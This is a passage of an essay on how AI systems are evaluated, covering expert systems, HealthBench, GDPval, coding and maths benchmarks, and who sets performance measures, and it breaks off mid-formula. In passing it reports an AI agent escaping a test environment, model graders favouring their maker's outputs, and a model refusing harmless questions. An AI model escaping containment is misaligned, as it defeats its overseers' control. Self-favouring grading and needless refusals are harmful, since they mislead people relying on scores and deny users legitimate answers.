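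The evaluators judged only the choice of drugs. Yu and colleagues left open whether physicians would accept the program and whether it would improve patients' care. Roy notes that users resisted many expert systems that performed very well technically.

The industry also fell short of expectations. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, reproduces a 1985 forecast that the market for expert systems would grow elevenfold by 1990. Gaines, who co-founded a series of workshops on knowledge acquisition in 1986, concludes that the large-scale transfer of human expertise to computers never happened. Some of the technology survived inside ordinary business software, where people stopped calling it AI.

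Smaller projects could work well. Gaines quotes a report from the drug company Eli Lilly about a specialist named Phil, who spent 40 hours a month checking data from a fermentation plant. Within a few weeks, Phil was satisfied that an expert system reached the same conclusions as he did from the same data, and the system took over the job. Staff called it "Phil in a box", and it paged Phil or an assistant when it detected a problem or was unsure. Relying on a single expert did no harm because Eli Lilly wanted Phil's judgement and Phil could confirm that the system reproduced it, although nobody could repeat that test after he retired in 1993.

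Clancey, who had helped to evaluate MYCIN, came to doubt that experts have a store of rules for engineers to extract. In his later view, an expert is an informant about how some part of the world behaves, such as a patient's body or a factory, and the expert and engineer build a model of it together. Mistaking that model for a copy of the expert's mind is an example of the frame of reference problem. The engineer contributes a good deal to the model, since experts don't usually have a suitable notation for what they know.

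Clancey also proposed that engineers design tools in the workplace, with social scientists and the people who would use the tools. Workers would try rough versions before the programmers had put much work into any one design. The social scientists would watch how the work got done and ask whether the tool addressed the most pressing problem. They might well notice the phone calls to the night shift. Programs would also raise an alarm when a case didn't fit their model, as the program at Eli Lilly did when it paged Phil.

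This is a sensible response to Forsythe's criticisms, but Clancey supported it with arguments and a few examples, and did not compare jointly designed tools with tools built from interviews. Joint design also gives up much of the independence in authorship that the textbook view assumes, because workers who help design a tool learn what it can do, and this is likely to affect what they ask of it.

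### Which lessons outlasted the rules?

Much of the trouble with expert systems came from asking experts for a procedure. Language models learn from text and examples, so a physician no longer has to explain how to recognise meningitis before a machine can do it. The bottleneck in its original form is gone, as are certainty factors and the interactions among hundreds of hand-written rules. A performance measure can also be much shorter than a procedure, and all eight of the evaluators in 1979 could probably have agreed to "Cover every likely organism and give no needless drugs." They would still have disagreed about the penicillin, because they disagreed about what was needed. That disagreement had nothing to do with how MYCIN worked, and would presumably have been the same if a language model had written the prescription.

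Experts also seem to have been more useful when they had a specific case to consider than when they had to state general rules. The MYCIN team built a program called TEIRESIAS that let physicians correct the rules while looking at a case that MYCIN had got wrong. The team never used all of it routinely, but they found that a specific case helped focus an expert's attention. The physicians who now write a separate rubric for each health question have the same advantage. But someone still has to convert their remarks into points, as MYCIN's engineers converted "suggests" into a number.

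Experts' standards go out of date as well. The team stopped developing MYCIN in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections. A doctor who prescribed one of the new drugs would have lost marks under an answer key that specialists wrote in 1978.

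## How good are the measures that domain experts write today?

Physicians, lawyers, accountants and other professionals now write many of the tests that AI companies use to compare models. But a company or research team usually decides what kinds of case to include, how to turn the experts' judgements into a score, and who or what does the grading. These decisions can change which model scores highest.

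### Physicians' rubrics and professionals' work

OpenAI's HealthBench tests how well language models answer questions about health. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty. Some are synthetic, and others came from people trying to make models fail. The National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports that the physicians helped define the criteria, wrote the rubrics and checked a model's grading against human judgement.

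Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if meeting it would send the user the wrong way, according to TechRound. A reply's score is

(points earned − penalties) / all the points it could have earned,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. The rubric gives 10 points for advising urgent care, 6 for asking the baby's age and 4 for plain language, and deducts 8 for recommending aspirin, which is dangerous for babies. A reply that does all four scores (20 − 8) / 20 = 0.6, while one that only advises urgent care scores 0.5. A physician might well think that no reply recommending aspirin should score higher than a harmless one, but even the maximum penalty of 10 points would only produce a tie. OpenAI decided to add up the points that the physician chose, much as MYCIN's engineers decided how to combine the physicians' certainties.

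GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark, covers work in 44 occupations. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says the name comes from gross domestic product, the company's starting point. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) say they took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, then selected the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each sector. They counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance and frequency. The language model GPT-4o classified the tasks.

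Professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work products, such as spreadsheets, legal documents and slides. They had 14 years' experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than a tenth of the applicants. Half the tasks would take a professional at least four hours. Humans reviewed each task at least three times.

Other professionals in the same occupation graded 220 of these tasks by ranking unlabelled results from models and a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Nobody had to write a rubric, so graders could draw on knowledge they might struggle to put into words. But Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, and tasks that involve talking to other people or using proprietary software. The instructions also supply the full context, which people at work often have to find out for themselves. GPT-5 did worse when an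 experiment removed some of that context.

| Decision | HealthBench | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases to include | OpenAI | OpenAI chose the occupations, professionals the tasks |
| What makes a result good | Physicians, in rubrics | Professionals, by comparing results |
| How judgements become a score | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who grades | GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model | Professionals, or a cheaper automated grader |

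### The same judgements, different scores

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met or exceeded the human experts on 70.9% of GDPval tasks. This score counts a tie as a success. If a model wins 30 comparisons out of 100, ties 40 and loses 30, the model and the experts each meet or exceed the other 70% of the time. If a tie counted as half a win, both would score 50%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, includes no GDPval score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own adaptation, GDPval-AA v2, and reports results as Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so under the usual Elo formula it would be expected to win about 44% of comparisons between the two. It also took fewer turns per task, 24 compared with 45.

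OpenAI now reports results on a newer health benchmark that uses conversations between clinicians and ChatGPT. *HealthBench Professional* reports that at least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5%. OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, presumably because a longer reply has more chances to satisfy a criterion. The physicians' rubrics list what a reply should contain, but somebody still has to decide how many points to deduct for extra length.

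OpenAI also chose examples that were difficult for its own current models. This is a sensible way to find room for improvement, but it means the benchmark depends on existing systems, as the ARC tests do. The selection probably puts OpenAI's models at a slight disadvantage, because questions they answered well were less likely to be included, even if Claude got them wrong.

The choice of grader could have the opposite effect. HealthBench Professional is graded by GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less well with human experts when it judged the work of capable OpenAI models. They note that models often favour their own answers. GPT-5.4 may or may not do so on medical rubrics.

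A stricter rule can make a capable system look much worse. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) had finance experts create 101 tasks, each with a model solution, and checked the agents' spreadsheets against up to 126 criteria. A spreadsheet passes only if all its answers are right and it fails no more than a few criteria at each level of importance. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks.

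Suppose an agent satisfies each of 120 equally important criteria 98% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 98%, but it satisfies all 120 on only 9% of tasks. Poeltl and colleagues' rule is less strict than requiring all 120, because it allows for mistakes by the AI judge. Many of the failures were also serious, such as paying a full month's salary twice a month. An accountant who wouldn't accept a financial model with even one such mistake has good reason to prefer a pass mark to an average.

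### How often do experts agree?

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians made to check HealthBench's automated grading. In each case, two to five physicians decided whether a model's reply met a criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two who marked at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases.

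Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in marks to some physicians being stricter than others, and 15.8% to the criterion. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case or on physicians' own inconsistency. Differences in strictness also explained almost none of the disagreement over MYCIN's prescriptions.

Physicians mostly agreed about very good and very bad replies and disagreed more about borderline ones. This is partly because the researchers used the same marks to measure both quality and agreement, but the pattern remained, though weaker, after they corrected for that.

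They also found a kind of disagreement that benchmark designers could reduce. Other physicians had already labelled some conversations as missing information or ambiguously worded. In those conversations, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as where there was no uncertainty. For example, if physicians disagreed in 20% of the clear cases, they would disagree in about 39% of these. But where medicine had no settled answer, they disagreed no more than usual. Adding the baby's age to a question about fever might therefore help physicians agree, though not very much, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

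All these judgements concern just 34 criteria, which physicians had already agreed were worth using. Physicians may well disagree more about the other 48,500 or so, most of which apply to only one conversation.

GDPval's professional graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored a preference for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human as 0, then subtracted the difference between two graders' scores from 1. Two people choosing at random would get 50% if they never declared a tie, and about 56% if they chose all three verdicts equally often. The automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, which is close to the human figure, but that figure isn't very high.

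Experts also disagree about which AI safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) compared models' choices between 92 pairs of research proposals with labels from experts. They estimated that humans would match the labels 77% of the time, while the best model matched 60%. Because the sample is so small, the model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the model may have done hardly better than chance. Training a model to match these labels would also teach it some choices that other competent people reject.

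As in the MYCIN study, disagreement does less harm when comparing systems. If one physician judges that a borderline reply meets a criterion and another doesn't, these differences tend to average out over 5,000 conversations, but preferences that experts share remain. GDPval's graders liked the layout of Claude Opus 4.1's documents and the accuracy of GPT-5's, and a single preference judgment combines both qualities. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 longer instructions, which mostly told it to check its formatting, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

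Poeltl and colleagues avoid some disagreements by picking a convention. Finance firms differ, for instance, on whether to show costs as negative numbers, so the researchers wrote a set of house standards and gave it to every agent, while keeping the grading criteria secret. This is fair to the agents and makes grading easier. It works because either convention is fine if everyone uses the same one. It would not work for deciding whether to give a patient a second antibiotic, because consistency alone doesn't make either choice acceptable.

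### Wrong answers in the key

Experts' answers can be disputed even when each question is meant to have one short, correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 such questions, written by nearly 1,000 experts in subjects from classics to chemistry. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicts about 29% of their official answers.

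One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, which lasted less than about a thousandth of a second. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may not behave like a noble gas, and doesn't normally count as part of the Earth's matter. Whoever wrote this trick question obviously knew some chemistry, but the trick doesn't work.

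The exam's organisers wanted questions that leading models couldn't answer, which made errors more common. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them have the wrong official answer. Models get 80% of the 950 sound questions right, so the organisers discard those and keep 190. They also keep all 50 faulty ones, because a model that gives the correct answer appears to have failed. This filtering raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%. Reviewers could have caught the errors, but the organisers told them to spend no more than about five minutes verifying an answer's rationale.

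The organisers later estimated that experts would disagree with about 15% of the answers, and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. If 15% of the answers are wrong, a system that got everything right would score about 85%. In OpenAI's September comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%, both using tools, so they are still below that level. As scores rise, a larger share of the answers marked wrong will actually be correct. OpenAI also selected HealthBench's conversations for difficulty, so faulty criteria may have accumulated there in the same way.

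### Tests that reject correct programs

In software, a computer can grade work by running tests. SWE-bench gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project and asks it to change the code. The hidden tests come from the project, whose programmers generally wrote them for their own solution. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen a sample of the problems for unfair tests and vague descriptions, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

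OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because some of the problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the tests were still unfair despite the screening. The company audited 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). It had picked problems that were likely to be faulty, so the rate for all 500 is probably lower, but those 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

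A test can reject a correct program by checking how it works inside. One of the problems concerned pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The project's programmers had added a function called "get_annotation" as part of their solution, and their tests called it by name, though the problem description never mentioned it. Another programmer could have produced exactly the behaviour users had asked for and still failed by giving the function a different name. A model that had memorized the original solution in training could reproduce the right name, so the test also rewarded memorization, the other fault OpenAI had found.

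The pylint programmers wrote the test to make sure that nobody broke their solution later, and calling a function by name is fine for that purpose. The test became unfair when other people used it to judge solutions that the programmers had never seen. In the textbook view's terms, the measure had independent authors and was finished before anyone built the models, but its content depended on one design.

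The coding company Cognition uses a broader standard in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which grades a change on whether the project's maintainer, the person responsible for its code, would accept it into the project. A maintainer can accept a solution with an unfamiliar function name, and can reject one that passes every test if, for example, it is needlessly complicated or ignores the project's conventions. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

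This standard is closer to what software teams need, but it is harder to apply consistently because maintainers' tastes differ. A model's developer can also tell it about those tastes. When OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version, FrontierCode 1.1, it instructed the model to follow the project's conventions, avoid unnecessary complexity and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says these instructions resemble those in its Codex coding product and that it didn't optimise the wording for the test. A human contractor would receive similar advice, but even a small benefit from the instructions could have changed the order of the models, because Astra scored 53.3% on the main set of tasks, Claude Opus 5 53.4% and Claude Fable 5 53.5%.

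### Putting the experts in charge

In *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)*, Gren and Dobslaw (2026) want experts to do more than fill in a format. Their proposal is for organisations that build their own systems on top of language models, for example to answer employees' questions about parental leave. Experts specify what the system should cover and what counts as a good answer. They then organise the documents it relies on, test its answers, and monitor it once people are using it. Engineers help, but they "cannot override expert judgment on matters of domain correctness".

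The specification doesn't have to be complete at the start. Gren and Dobslaw say it typically takes three to five rounds of testing and revision to meet the experts' standards, and every fault users later report becomes a new test. This cycle closely resembles the one Cannavale and colleagues found among teams building AI agents, except that the experts run it.

The AI system also suggests test cases. For a system that records patients' details, it might suggest a child whose parents are divorced. Such suggestions could remind experts of cases that would otherwise come up only after a complaint. They could also anchor experts on the kinds of case that the AI generates easily, so experts would do well to write their own list first.

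There is very little evidence so far that the framework works. Gren and Dobslaw mention early tests but give no data from them, and many of their examples are hypothetical. They report that converting one personnel department's Word files into a simpler format improved the system's accuracy "substantially", without saying by how much. That improvement came from a technical change, so we can't infer much from it about the value of expert control. They don't compare their method with a project in which engineers kept the final say.

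They acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is that few experts know how to manage a set of software tests. They suggest that departments hire more technically skilled people, and that developers build a platform on which experts can work without writing code. But the platform's developers would then be choosing the format again. If it offered only "pass" and "fail", a personnel expert who thought an answer would suit a manager but confuse a new employee couldn't record this.

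The framework also relies on somebody being able to settle disagreements. Gren and Dobslaw found that senior experts often interpreted the same company policy differently. They have the experts resolve these differences while preparing the documents, unless one person is already responsible for the subject. This relies on a company's authority to decide matters such as its own leave policy, which nobody has over the treatment of meningitis.

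### Nurses and journalists

Experts notice things that other people miss, such as the danger of aspirin or a gross profit figure that leaves out some of the income. The dietitians in Szymanski and colleagues' study likewise set limits on sugar and fibre, while lay users asked for advice they could follow. Physicians should therefore help write medical benchmarks, but expertise in one field doesn't help much in deciding how to weigh different fields against each other.

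The 220 GDPval tasks that professionals graded include five from each occupation, so every occupation has equal weight. Suppose model A does as well as the human experts on 80% of nursing tasks and 40% of journalism tasks, while model B manages 50% and 80%. With equal weights, B leads by 65% to 60%. If there are 50 nurses for every journalist and occupations are weighted by number of workers, A leads by about 79% to 51%. Nurses and journalists know what good work is in their own fields, but they can't determine which weighting to use from that knowledge alone.

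Engineers aren't experts on this either, but they tend to make the decision because they build the benchmark. They could leave it to an economist, a hospital or a public body. Experts may also object to the whole exercise, as 25 Fields Medal winners did in September 2026 when they criticised AI companies for treating famous mathematical problems as benchmarks.

Some choices do need engineers. A physician can't tell from a good reply whether the rubric was in the model's training data, whether the automated grader favours its own maker's models, or whether a different set of tools would have changed the result. Even then, engineers often need an expert's help to interpret what they find. A log can show that a model's program failed because a function was missing, but only someone who understands the program can tell that the program didn't need that function.

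## What happens when an outside body sets the test?

An outside body that neither builds AI systems nor needs one has no product to defend, so it seems well placed to write a fair measure. An early proposal for such a test, which used a human judge instead of a formula, came from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. In one version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner, and a machine passes if the judge takes it for a person.

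The rule for the Turing test was complete decades before anyone built a machine that could converse well. It also doesn't depend on how the machine works, because the judge sees only the messages. But a judge who has met one chatbot remembers which questions exposed it, so the next machine faces a harder test under the same rule. The rule also affects how machines are designed. A machine that multiplied two ten-digit numbers instantly would reveal that it wasn't human, so anyone who wanted it to pass would have to slow it down.

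*Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*, a 2000 white paper from the American standards agency NIST, objected that Turing's test measures only how well a machine pretends to be intelligent. It cited the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following rules for matching symbols. The replies could satisfy a judge even though the person understands none of them. Anyone who thinks this person should fail the test needs a measure that refers to how the replies are produced, and so has to give up independence in content, unlike someone who only wants the messages answered.

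### A contest for speech recognition

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for much early AI research without measuring the results. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses interviews and archives to trace how this changed. In the early 1980s, DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to assess the projects they funded, and judged researchers' talks partly by "body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

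In 1985 one of the managers, Allen Sears, proposed a contest in speech recognition. Teams would work on the same task, and DARPA would score their programs on recordings that no team had heard. The winner would get the grant, but every team would have to share its methods. The score was a crude measure, the share of words that a program transcribed correctly. If a program transcribes "Do not give the patient any more penicillin this evening" but leaves out "not", it scores 90%, the same as if it had left out "the".

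Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first contest in 1987, between two programs. A team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which uses statistics learned from examples to find the most probable words for a recording. BBN's program won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach beat hand-written rules decisively.

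According to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's program, linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". A panel of those linguists might well have rejected BBN's design, but DARPA scored programs without considering how they worked, so an unfashionable method could win. This is good evidence for the textbook view that one can judge a machine by its results alone.

The recordings had to be new because anyone who tries enough programs on one test will find one that does well by luck. Suppose 1,000 programs guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions. The best will probably get about 66 right, but on 100 new questions it should get only about 50. Researchers later ignored this danger and put many test sets online, where popular ones drew millions of downloads and evaluations. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems,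 says benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

Through the contests, DARPA could see what its funding produced, and researchers could distinguish a large advance from a small one. The format soon spread to information retrieval and computer vision, and NIST and DARPA sponsored further competitions. Koch and Peterson add that DARPA chose problems of military and commercial use and divided them into tasks that researchers could manage. To judge what was manageable, DARPA had to know roughly what existing programs could do. The choice of what to transcribe therefore depended somewhat on the programs, even though the rule for scoring a transcript did not.

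### Could NIST measure intelligence in general?

Someone choosing a robot or a control system for a building needs measures other than word accuracy. In 2000, some two dozen researchers contributed to NIST's white paper for a workshop on measuring intelligent systems of any kind. They distinguished two lists of measurements. A *vector of performance* records required results, such as a room's temperature and humidity. A *vector of intelligence* records properties that should help a system succeed. They suggested 25 such properties, including how far ahead the system plans and how many objects it can store.

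They soon found that the intelligence and performance lists could rank devices differently. A simple thermostat may keep a room at the right temperature, while a more intelligent device that also adjusts the humidity and looks for patterns in the owner's commands may do that job worse. The second device would score higher on intelligence but lower on performance.

Another difficulty was that success depends on who is judging, as with Russell and Norvig's taxi. One contributor, Lawrence Fogel, wrote that "there can be no absolute metric."

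Contests between robots raised a further problem, because a well-designed body needs less intelligent control. A robot with wide wheels, for example, needs less skill to cross a gap. To compare the control systems, the organisers would have to give every team the same body, which would mean specifying part of the design in order to measure the rest.

The white paper also recommends intelligent systems only for jobs where nobody can list all the relevant variables beforehand, because a simpler device would do if the buyer could write a complete specification. NIST would therefore have had to write measures for the jobs whose requirements are hardest to specify completely. The recommendation is too strong as a general rule, since chess has complete rules and still takes considerable intelligence to play well. But it fits robots that have to explore unfamiliar places, which were among the machines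 NIST wanted to test.

A year later, three NIST researchers narrowed the aim. In *Measuring Performance and Intelligence of Intelligent Systems* (2001), Messina, Meystel and Reeker say that testers must define a system's job and expected performance at the outset, and test it only on jobs within its specifications. They imagine an office robot asked to get the necessary signatures on a document. It has to work out who may sign, find them, and change its plans if one of them is away.

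One could score this robot on whether it comes back with the right signatures. Messina and colleagues list 18 abilities to test, and several of them assume a particular kind of machine. For example, the robot should combine data from multiple sensors and update its models of the world. A robot that asked each person it met for directions might collect every signature without keeping any model of the building, much as Agre's game-playing program managed without a map. That robot would still lose marks for having no model to update.

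The 2000 white paper mentioned researchers who denied that robots need an internal model of the world, and said that those researchers' own machines contained one under another name. NIST had no robot to sell, but its researchers had taken a side in the field's arguments about design, and their theory of how robots should work influenced what they proposed to measure.

### How tests influence designs

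Engineers can see from a published score what to improve. Whether this helps research depends on what else they learn from the test. Koch and Peterson mention a 1988 manifesto on evaluation by the AI researchers Paul Cohen and Adele Howe, who wanted evaluation to guide every stage of a project, from the choice of task onwards. Cohen and Howe thought a performance score was less useful to other researchers than an explanation of why a program worked and where it would fail. They recommended removing one component at a time to see what changed, and testing programs at their known limits.

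They had learned some of this from their own mistakes. They built a program that chose investments and vaguely planned to compare its choices with an expert's. They realised only afterwards that the comparison was impossible, because there are many good ways to invest and two good portfolios seldom match. They could ask the expert to grade the program's choices instead, but they warned that experts can be too generous and that a grade doesn't show whether the program is better than the expert.

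Stanley and Lehman (2015), in *Case Study 2*, have a more basic objection. They argue that pursuing human-level AI and routinely judging papers by performance can hold research back, and they propose criteria that don't depend on progress towards an objective. An objective can mislead, as in a maze where the route to the exit first leads away from it. A robot that always steps closer to the exit may walk into a dead end right beside it and stay there.

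Lehman has since extended the argument with Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the textbook that recommends external performance measures. Their paper *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks make it hard for an idea to survive until its value becomes clear. For example, researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical methods dominated for many years. Neural translation won on benchmarks only once it had enough data, computing power and engineering.

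Lotfi and colleagues admit that nobody can observe the ideas that were abandoned because of benchmarks, and that the examples they cite all eventually succeeded. Their examples therefore show delay at most, and some of that delay was unavoidable because neural translation needed computers that didn't yet exist. They accept external measures where the task fixes the right answer, such as whether a photograph contains a bird. They worry more about measures of whether a system is safe or aligned with human values, because people have to work out through discussion what those words require.

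The most detailed historical evidence comes from Koch and Peterson, who estimated how often researchers published on different machine learning methods between 1993 and 2018. Work on neural networks grew very rapidly from 2013, while work on the alternatives stayed roughly level and so became a much smaller share of the field. The turning point was a 2012 image-recognition contest, which the neural network AlexNet won by more than 10 percentage points. AlexNet's design closely resembled one from 1989, but graphics processors let its makers train a far larger version.

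The publication counts are evidence that the field narrowed, but Koch and Peterson's claim that benchmarks helped create a "monoculture" is an interpretation. They argue that when a high score is the main route to publication, the safest choice is to make small improvements to the leading method. This is plausible, but researchers may also have moved to neural networks because they worked better. Koch and Peterson report that many methods flourished during 25 years of benchmarking before 2012, so benchmarks alone can't have caused the narrowing. They also give weight to cheap graphics processors, large datasets and spending by companies such as Google. Separating these causes would require a comparable field that had the processors and the money but not the benchmarks.

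### Questions chosen because a model got them wrong

Designs also influence tests. In November 2026, researchers at Google published a set of questions that people find easy and AI models sometimes get wrong, in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026). One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Google also builds AI models, so it is a rival to OpenAI and Anthropic and isn't an outside body when the test is used on its own models.

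The researchers wrote candidate questions and kept only those that at least one of five leading models got wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that a leading model's failure would look absurd. The researchers then wrote variations on each question, such as the same puzzle with different names or a different layout, and again kept only those that some model had failed. Four people attempted each original question without tools, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three solved. After further checks, they had 136 groups of four related questions, or 544 in all.

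Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The single-try score is the average share of correct answers. The consistency score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Single try | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
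| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first five models are the most consistent, averaging 85.8% on the second measure. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get 16 in a row only 70% of the time. It does much better because its mistakes are concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image.

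Some of the differences come from a scoring decision. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, and Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because the questions are harmless. Without that rule, the model's consistency score would have been 67.4%.

The selection of questions makes the scores harder to interpret. Kelly and colleagues removed the questions that every model on their panel always got right, so a model that scores 97% on the exam should fail fewer than 3% of all easy questions. They say the exam isn't a fair sample of everyday queries.

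Selection can also distort comparisons. Suppose models A and B each get 980 of 1,000 easy questions right but miss different ones. A test made only of the 20 questions that A missed gives A 0% and B 100%, although they are equally good. Humanity's First Exam largely avoids this, because 16 of the 18 models came out after Google had finished collecting questions. But new models may share weaknesses with the same company's older ones. The panel that screened the variations had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, so it had fewer chances to find the weaknesses of OpenAI's models. That may have helped OpenAI's models a little, though they could easily be the most consistent anyway.

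The selection had the opposite effect on human scores. People answered 80.3% of the original candidate questions correctly, and 90.8% of those that were kept. The researchers had removed the questions that people found hard and kept the ones that models found hard, much as the designers of the ARC tests aim to do. Even so, the leading models beat the human average on a single try. Nobody measured how consistent people would be over 16 attempts, and they might do worse as they tired.

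### After several rounds

A test may stop distinguishing between AI systems as they improve. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When its Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the technology outlet QbitAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version by September 2026. The two versions aren't identical, but no plausible change to the problems could explain most of that rise. Epoch declared the tier saturated. A later model can beat that score by at most 2.4 points, however much better it is at mathematics.

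Lotfi and colleagues cite *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of sixty benchmarks, as evidence that saturation has become the norm. The usual response is to write a harder test, but Kelly and colleagues show that a stricter scoring rule can sometimes work instead. Their five most consistent models score within 2.2 points of one another on a single try, but the same models' consistency scores span 11.9 points.

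Whoever writes the next test has studied how current systems did on the last one, and the builders have studied that test too. After a few rounds, the tests and the systems have shaped each other, even if the two groups never met. Outside assessors embedded in AI companies will know even more about the designs. Having an outside body write the tests therefore doesn't keep them independent of the designs, in time or content, over repeated rounds.

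An outside test still does some good. In DARPA's contests, BBN couldn't pick the recordings on which its program did best, and its rivals were tested on the same ones. This protection is weaker when there are many outside tests, because a company can choose which results to announce. If two equally good models are compared on 20 tests, each will lead on about ten, and each company can truthfully report only the tests its model won. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks developers highlight work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for positioning a product.

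When an outside body sets the test, how independent the test is of the systems' design depends on how the body chooses new questions. Suppose it tests speech recognition every year on new recordings from the same 50 offices. The winning programs may become much better at handling office recordings, but last year's errors don't affect which recordings are used this year. If the body instead uses only recordings that last year's winner got wrong, that program's weaknesses determine the content of the test. A new program could then score well by being good at those recordings, even if it were worse at everything else.

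The second method keeps a test difficult, at least for a while. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that when people repeatedly collect new questions to defeat the current models, progress can stall after a few rounds. The first method will eventually produce a test that every good system passes. Such a test can't rank the leading systems, but someone who runs one of the 50 offices would probably be glad that they all pass.

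## Who has the right to decide what counts as success?

A person can know how to write a good performance measure without having any right to make others accept it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that whoever knows best may therefore give the orders. A dietitian may know how much sugar a family should eat, but the family doesn't have to obey. Authority doesn't guarantee competence either. The European Commission was entitled to set the test for vacuum cleaners, but the General Court annulled the test it set. The judges could do this without knowing how to design a better one.

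How much authority someone needs to set a performance measure depends on how it is used. A company can score its own models and sell the best one without anyone's permission. But if the score determines whether a competitor may train a larger model, or which job applicants get an interview, the people affected can reasonably ask who gave those who chose the measure the authority to do so.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

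In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that would bind its competitors as well as itself. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They say that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause hurt the company's competitive position.

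Their preferred yardstick is *perplexity*, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model then predicts text it hasn't seen. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next,

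perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*).

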